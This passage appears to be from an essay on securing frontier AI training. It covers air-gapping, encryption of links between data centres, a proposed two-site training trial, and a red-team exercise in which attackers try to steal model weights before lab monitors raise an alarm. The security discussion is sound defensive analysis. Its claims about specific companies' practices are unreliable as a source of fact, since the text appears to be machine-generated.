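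The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless staff approved them. OpenAI later decided to remove live internet access from frontier training, which suggests that the earlier measures had left some of that access in place.

Microsoft's account of the Fairwater network doesn't mention encryption. Azure's documentation describes MACsec encryption for customer traffic between its data centres, so the AI links probably have it too. But a single layer of commercial encryption doesn't meet the draft SL5 standard. No frontier laboratory appears to have said publicly that it trains its best models behind a strict air gap, or that it connects its training sites with Type 1 encryptors.

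### A two-site trial

A laboratory could settle much of this by training a model of at least 100 billion parameters at one site, then repeating the run across two sites that exchange updates every 500 steps through two encryptors in series. Both runs would use the same data and number of chips. Comparing them would show how much splitting the run between sites affects the model's quality and the training time. Repeating the two-site run with one exchange a day would test whether couriers could replace the link.

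The engineers should also measure the encryptors under real training traffic, which arrives in bursts that a manufacturer's speed test may not include. They would record lost packets, delays during key changes and the longest wait any exchange caused.

The two-site run is also a good time to hold the attack trial suggested earlier for CSfC, with the attackers trying to steal a copy of the model. If they succeeded before the laboratory's monitors raised an alarm, the laboratory would have to slow the link, shrink the updates or move the run to one site.

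Microsoft and Meta could help outsiders judge whether training needs fast links by publishing how much of their link capacity a single run uses. If a run needs only a few gigabits per second, existing Type 1 encryptors are fast enough. If it needs hundreds of terabits per second, a laboratory that wants certified encryptors will have to train at one site or wait for much faster encryptors.
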